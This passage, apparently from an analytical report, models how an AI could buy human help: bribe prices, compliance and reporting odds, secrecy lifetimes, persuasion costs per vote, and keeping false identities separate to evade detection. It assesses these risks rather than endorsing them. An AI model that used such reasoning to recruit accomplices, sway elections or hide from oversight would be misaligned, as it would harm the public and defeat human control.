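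In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customers' data. A later lawsuit alleges that one worker took $200 for each photograph of customer records. Coinbase dismissed the staff involved, refused to pay a $20 million ransom, and offered the same sum as a reward for information about the criminals. Indian police arrested a former support agent in December. The company expected the breach to cost it between $180 million and $400 million, far more than such bribes.

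Apart from the deceived employers and perhaps the driver, these people knowingly broke rules or laws, which puts them in grade 5. Nobody had to convert the support staff to a cause. But the known cases come mostly from arrests and investigations, so they leave out undiscovered schemes and people who refused. Some people turn down very large sums. In 2020, a Russian man offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory as much as $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and the man went to jail.

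### Whose money, and in whose name

An AI needs money before it can pay anyone. In the TaskRabbit test and the San Francisco shop, people provided it, and Claude's first attempt at shopkeeping suggests that earning it isn't trivial. But an agent that buys things for a company already controls money it doesn't own, and could spend some of it on its own aims if nobody checked. An AI that can do remote office work might also earn wages under someone else's identity, as the North Korean workers did. It could also get money through fraud, as the losses to fake executives show.

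Another obstacle is that the law doesn't generally treat an AI as a person, so it can't sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but PYMNTS reports that the law required a human notary. A company or a human partner can do these things for an AI, as Andon Labs did. Digital currency avoids some of this difficulty because anyone who controls a wallet can send money without a bank. But workers usually have to exchange the currency through a business that checks identities, and the firms that issue dollar-linked coins can freeze those coins.

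An AI that hires people also has to deal with minimum wages, taxes and work permits. Claude's offer of $10 an hour shows how easily an AI can get employment law wrong. A company can comply by hiring a payroll firm, and an AI acting through a company could do the same. But that leaves records and involves accountants and managers who might ask what the money is for. An AI that avoids them has to rely on people willing to break the law, who cost more and can be arrested.

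### Checking the work

An AI in a data center can't see whether somebody has painted a wall. In YeckehZaare's audit, 37% of the task listings asked for photographs and 31% asked for proof of identity, but people can fake both. Digital work is easier to check. GPT-4, for example, tried to log in to the account it had paid for. For physical work, an AI could pay a second stranger to inspect the result. This costs more, but neither person has to know why the work matters. In a shop, an AI can watch the workers itself, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna monitored its staff.

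Workers may also do a harmful job less thoroughly than the payer wants. In the second Zurich experiment, people in the immoral job could give up 0.20 francs to reduce the harm it did, and they did so in about 34% of their choices. People in a beneficial job gave up the same amount to increase the good it did in only 17% of their choices. An AI could prevent workers from holding back by paying for results, if it could measure them.

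Cheating is probably a bigger problem with illegal work, because neither side can go to court. The people who most readily took the immoral jobs in Zurich were those who had already lied for money, and they might well lie to an employer too. On lawful websites, a third party protects both sides by holding the payment until the work is done, and an employer can use a series of small jobs to see who is reliable before offering a large one. Neither method stops a worker from going to the police. The Tesla employee did so despite the offer of $1 million, and Coinbase's reward gave accomplices a reason to do the same.

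Workers who don't know a job's purpose have much less to report. A courier who delivers an ordinary parcel for the usual fee has no reason to alert anyone. But hiding the purpose works only if each part of the job looks innocent, and every additional worker is another person who might notice something wrong.

### What $100,000 would buy

Suppose an AI controls $100,000, as Luna did. The table shows roughly how much help that would buy, ignoring taxes, fees and failed jobs. It leaves out grades 1 and 2 because people usually overlook an AI, or rely on it, without being paid to.

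| Grade | Price | What $100,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Unwitting help | $25 a task, the median on RentAHuman in February 2026 | 4,000 small tasks |
| 4. Lawful paid work knowingly done for an AI | $50 an hour, a common asking rate on the site | 2,000 hours, or about one full-time worker for a year |
| 5. Knowingly breaking rules or laws | About $20,000 each, the average for the three Americans who pleaded guilty in November 2025 | Five people |
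| 6. Lasting loyalty at personal risk | No going rate | Perhaps nobody |
| 7. Coordinated action by large numbers | $100,000 shared among a million people | 10 cents each |

The median price comes from Mehta and Deshkumar, and the hourly rate comes from Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*. Both are advertised prices, which may differ from what finished work costs. If the AI paid for all the small tasks and half of them failed, it would have 2,000 results. If workers knew the tasks were harmful and wanted nearly double the pay, as in the first Zurich experiment, the money would pay for about 2,100 tasks, and some people would refuse them all.

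The row for grade 5 is even rougher because it is based on three people who got caught, who don't represent everyone who might accept. A clerk with access to valuable records may take far less than $20,000 or refuse any amount. Still, a few such people would be enough for some published scenarios. Bostrom's AI needed one person to mix some vials, and Karnofsky's needed allies to rent servers in their own names, although the servers would cost far more than $100,000.

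A larger budget would help more with the first three rows than with the last two. A believer like Philby would be more useful than a paid agent like Ames to an AI that needs someone to protect it for years or stay silent under questioning.

Coordinated action is sometimes cheap. At the cost per extra vote of the Michigan letters, $100,000 would get about 52,000 more people to vote, though the sender couldn't choose how they voted. Action that demands more of people can cost far more. RAND estimated that in the 1990s, hiring more recruiters cost the American military about $15,600 for each additional recruit. At that rate, $100,000 would have added six recruits, and their pay would have been an additional cost.

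## How do the odds change with the number of people needed?

Suppose each person an AI asks for help has a 10% chance of agreeing. If the AI needs five particular people, it will almost never get them all. If it needs any one person out of a hundred, it will almost always find one. A low compliance rate can therefore ruin one plan and hardly affect another. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the rates in earlier experiments ranged from almost nobody to nearly everybody, depending on the request.

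### One yes or five

If c is each person's chance of complying, and people decide independently of one another, then:

chance that all n people comply = cⁿ

chance that at least one of n people complies = 1 – (1 – c)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 10% chance of complying, the chance that five particular people all comply is 1 in 100,000, while the chance that at least one of 100 people complies is 99.997%. A march that needs permits from five officials fails if one of them refuses, but its organizers can ask 100 people to carry the banner and need only one to agree.

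Needing five people is not hard in itself. Suppose an AI needs five different jobs done and can approach several candidates for each.

| Candidates for each job | Chance of filling all five jobs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 50 | 97% |

It is easy to find fifty candidates to move boxes, but perhaps only three people have a key to the server room. With three candidates, the chance of filling even one job that requires the key is 27%.

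When the AI asks many people, the share who agree becomes predictable. Out of 1,000 people, about 100 will agree, and 95% of the time the number will be between 81 and 119. The AI would almost certainly get enough people for a plan that needs 50, but not for one that needs 500.

### When people influence one another

Both formulas assume that people's answers are independent, which is often false. In an extreme case, everyone in one workplace out of ten obeys the AI because the boss there has endorsed it, and nobody obeys it in the other nine. Each person still has a 10% chance of complying. But the chance that five people from the same workplace all comply is also 10%, and so is the chance that at least one of 100 people from the same workplace complies. Shared influence therefore helps an AI that needs everyone it asks to comply, but hurts an AI that needs only one person, unless it can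 ask in many workplaces.

Refusals can spread too. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when two companions refused to continue. An AI that talks to each person separately can keep them from learning that others have refused.

Asking the same person repeatedly raises a similar problem. If each request has an independent 10% chance of success, ten requests give a 65% chance of at least one yes. But if a tenth of people would always agree and the rest never would, asking everyone ten times still gets a yes from only a tenth of them. Real people are probably somewhere in between, so each refusal is some evidence that the next request will also fail.

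### When a refusal leads to a report

Most refusals do an AI little harm, but some people will tell someone about the request. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is 63% after 100 requests and 99.996% after 1,000. That chance is lower if reports cluster, as they might when colleagues discuss the same odd email, but a plan that leads to one report would then tend to lead to several.

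An AI can limit this risk by asking people one at a time and stopping when it has enough helpers. Suppose each person agrees with probability c, reports the request with probability r, and otherwise does nothing. Then:

chance of getting k helpers before the first report = (c / (c + r))ᵏ

| Helpers needed | 10% agree, 1% report | 1% agree, 1% report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 3% |
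| 10 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.9% | Practically zero |

For secret rule-breaking, the ratio of agreements to reports matters more than the rate of agreement. If only 1% of people agreed and 0.1% reported the request, the odds would be the same as in the middle column, but the AI would have to ask ten times as many people.

Reporting a bribe is also a behavior, so the attitude–behavior gap applies to it. A man who believes that people should report bribes may just delete the offer. If the gap reduces reports and agreements by the same proportion, it slows the AI down but doesn't make the plan less likely to work.

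The formula assumes that any report ends the plan and that nobody who agrees later confesses. But managers and police ignore some reports. If only one report in ten led to an investigation, the chance of an investigation after 1,000 requests would fall from near certainty to 63%. Confessions, however, make a secret harder to keep the longer it has to last.

### How long secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled how quickly secrets get out as more people share them. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have involved far too many people to stay hidden. His formula is:

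L = 1 – e^(–t × (1 – (1 – p)^N))

Here L is the probability that the secret gets out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of leaking it in a year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them leaks it in a given year is 1 – (1 – p)^N.

To estimate the leak rate p, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and worked backward to the lowest rate that fit.

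| Scandal | People involved, by his count | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the PRISM rate, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5% can have about 2,500 members for five years, 1,250 for ten years or 125 for a century. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit drops to about 42.

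These figures rest on poor data. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 knew, the leak rate would be 100 times higher and the limits 100 times lower. The Tuskegee study is an odd test of secrecy because its doctors published results in medical journals. The sample also includes only secrets that came out, which could make the leak rate too high. Grimes acknowledges the inflated head counts and the missing secrets, but expects true leak rates to be mostly higher than his estimate. Nobody can check that expectation without knowing how many secrets remain. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique, argues that the study is too flawed to justify dismissing even fairly large conspiracies.

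The mathematics also has problems. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error that affected groups whose size changes over time, but this did not change the limits above. The yearly chance of a leak cannot exceed 1, so the formula still gives even a conspiracy of a billion people a 37% chance of lasting a year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used nearly the same leak rate but counted in weeks, which gave 2.1 million telecommunications workers a 95% chance of exposure within 20 weeks. Counting in years would have extended that to about three years. For groups of a few hundred or a few thousand, the choice between weeks and years hardly matters.

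Only people who know the secret count toward N, so an AI could use many unwitting helpers without adding to this particular risk.

Recruiting people is probably riskier than keeping the secret afterward. At the PRISM rate, 1,000 insiders have about a 0.4% chance of exposing a secret in a year. If 1% of people report improper requests, making 1,000 of them will almost certainly lead to at least one report. Neither rate is well established, but insiders usually have jobs or reputations to protect, while a stranger who gets an illegal offer has little reason to keep quiet.

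### Reach

An open appeal doesn't need secrecy, so its sender can approach as many people as will listen. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that audience size usually determines how much such an appeal achieves. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

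If a leaflet gets one reader in 1,000 to march and reaches 10,000 readers, it adds ten marchers. Making it three times as persuasive would raise that to 30, while getting the original to a million readers would raise it to 1,000. Reaching more people helps because the organizers don't care which people come, but it would not help them get a permit from one stubborn official.

With AI, a campaign no longer needs a person for every conversation, which used to limit its reach. It still has to get people's attention. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even as AI spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* says the worst predictions about AI in recent national elections did not come true partly because of how people get information and decide whom to trust.

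### What a persuaded voter costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate what it costs to reach voters. They divide persuasion into two steps, because a voter must receive a message before accepting it.

In one experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the same fees at state colleges as local residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, but the increase had shrunk to about five points after five weeks. In a second experiment, on three issues, a chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

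The researchers then used advertisements on Meta's platforms to try to get people to talk to a chatbot outside these experiments. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a site that pays participants in studies. For comparison, they estimated the cost of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote | Votes available |
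|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement for a chatbot | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 | Not estimated |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 | 57,000, if half of American adults saw it |
| Chatbot through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 | 5,500 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

The chatbot looks cheaper largely because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep 100% of its effect in real life, while the YouTube advertisement would keep only 1%. They had asked 12 experts how well an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to real life, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per vote. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per vote.

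The word "vote" also overstates what the experiments measured, which was support for policies. Nobody checked whether anyone voted differently. If some of the people who were persuaded didn't vote, or voted for their usual party anyway, each vote would cost more.

### A close election

In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and with it the presidency. A campaign that changes few votes can decide an election that close.

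Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with a reward, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. In a state with five million adults, the same response rate would produce about 44,000 conversations. If the effect were five percentage points, those conversations would yield 2,200 votes at a cost of about $160,000. That could overturn a margin of 537 votes but not one of 10,000. A larger budget would not help much once everyone had seen the advertisement.

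Even 2,200 is optimistic, because changing a vote for a candidate is usually harder than changing an opinion on a policy. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale of preference. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved people about ten points. But a voter who moves from 10 to 14 on the Trump–Harris scale still votes for Trump. The human campaigns that Kalla and Broockman studied had almost no effect on general elections by polling day.

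An AI would also have to know in advance which election would be close, and its rivals could campaign too. But voters who refuse to talk to the chatbot don't hurt its candidate, unless news of the campaign turns other voters against the candidate.

### Does repetition add up?

A persuader that can't reach more people might reach the same people more often. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that one advertisement is a tiny share of the political messages a person sees in a lifetime. Each message could have a very small effect even if together they largely determined what people think.

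The total effect of repeated messages depends on how quickly each message's effect fades. Suppose a weekly message raises support by one point, and half of any effect disappears before the next message. Support will never rise more than two points above where it started. If 90% of the effect survived each week, the limit would be ten points.

Researchers know little about the actual upper limit on influence. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that one short article or video clip affected opinion for up to a week, but concluded that a reliable test of repeated exposure would require an unrealistic number of participants. Repetition can also backfire. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Support for action rose among those who viewed scientific authority favorably and fell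 among those who viewed it unfavorably.

A chatbot that people already use every week has an advantage over the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' advertisements, because no one has to pay for ads to reach its users. If it slightly favored one side in its answers, it could repeat the message to millions of people for years.

### Does scale give the persuader away?

That many conversations would also leave a lot of evidence. If one user in a million noticed a slant and complained with documentation, 100 million users would produce 100 such complaints. Researchers could also ask the chatbot the same political question thousands of times and tally its answers.

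Finding a slant in a chatbot is easier than proving its cause, since a chatbot can favor one side without anyone intending it. Showing that the slant changed opinions may be harder still, because Baum and colleagues could not test repeated exposure. So scale makes it more likely that somebody notices the messages, but the company running the chatbot might not act on what they find.

The consequences of detection also depend on whether investigators can connect one case to the rest. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that an AI agent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks meant to catch automated survey answers. At that rate, an agent facing 1,000 independent checks would have an 86% chance of failing at least one. The survey company would still keep 998 out of 1,000 answers if it discarded only those that failed,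 but it could discard them all if it could trace the failures to a single source.

An AI that hides behind many false identities therefore has reason to keep them separate, with different names, accounts and ways of writing. This is harder when its helpers have to work together. Five people can each copy a file without knowing about the others, but they will probably talk to one another if they have to guard the same building.

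The odds also depend on how long the AI needs someone's help. If it needs a single act, such as copying a password, a report the next morning may come too late to stop it. If it needs an official to keep approving its access for ten years, one report during that time could be enough to end the arrangement.
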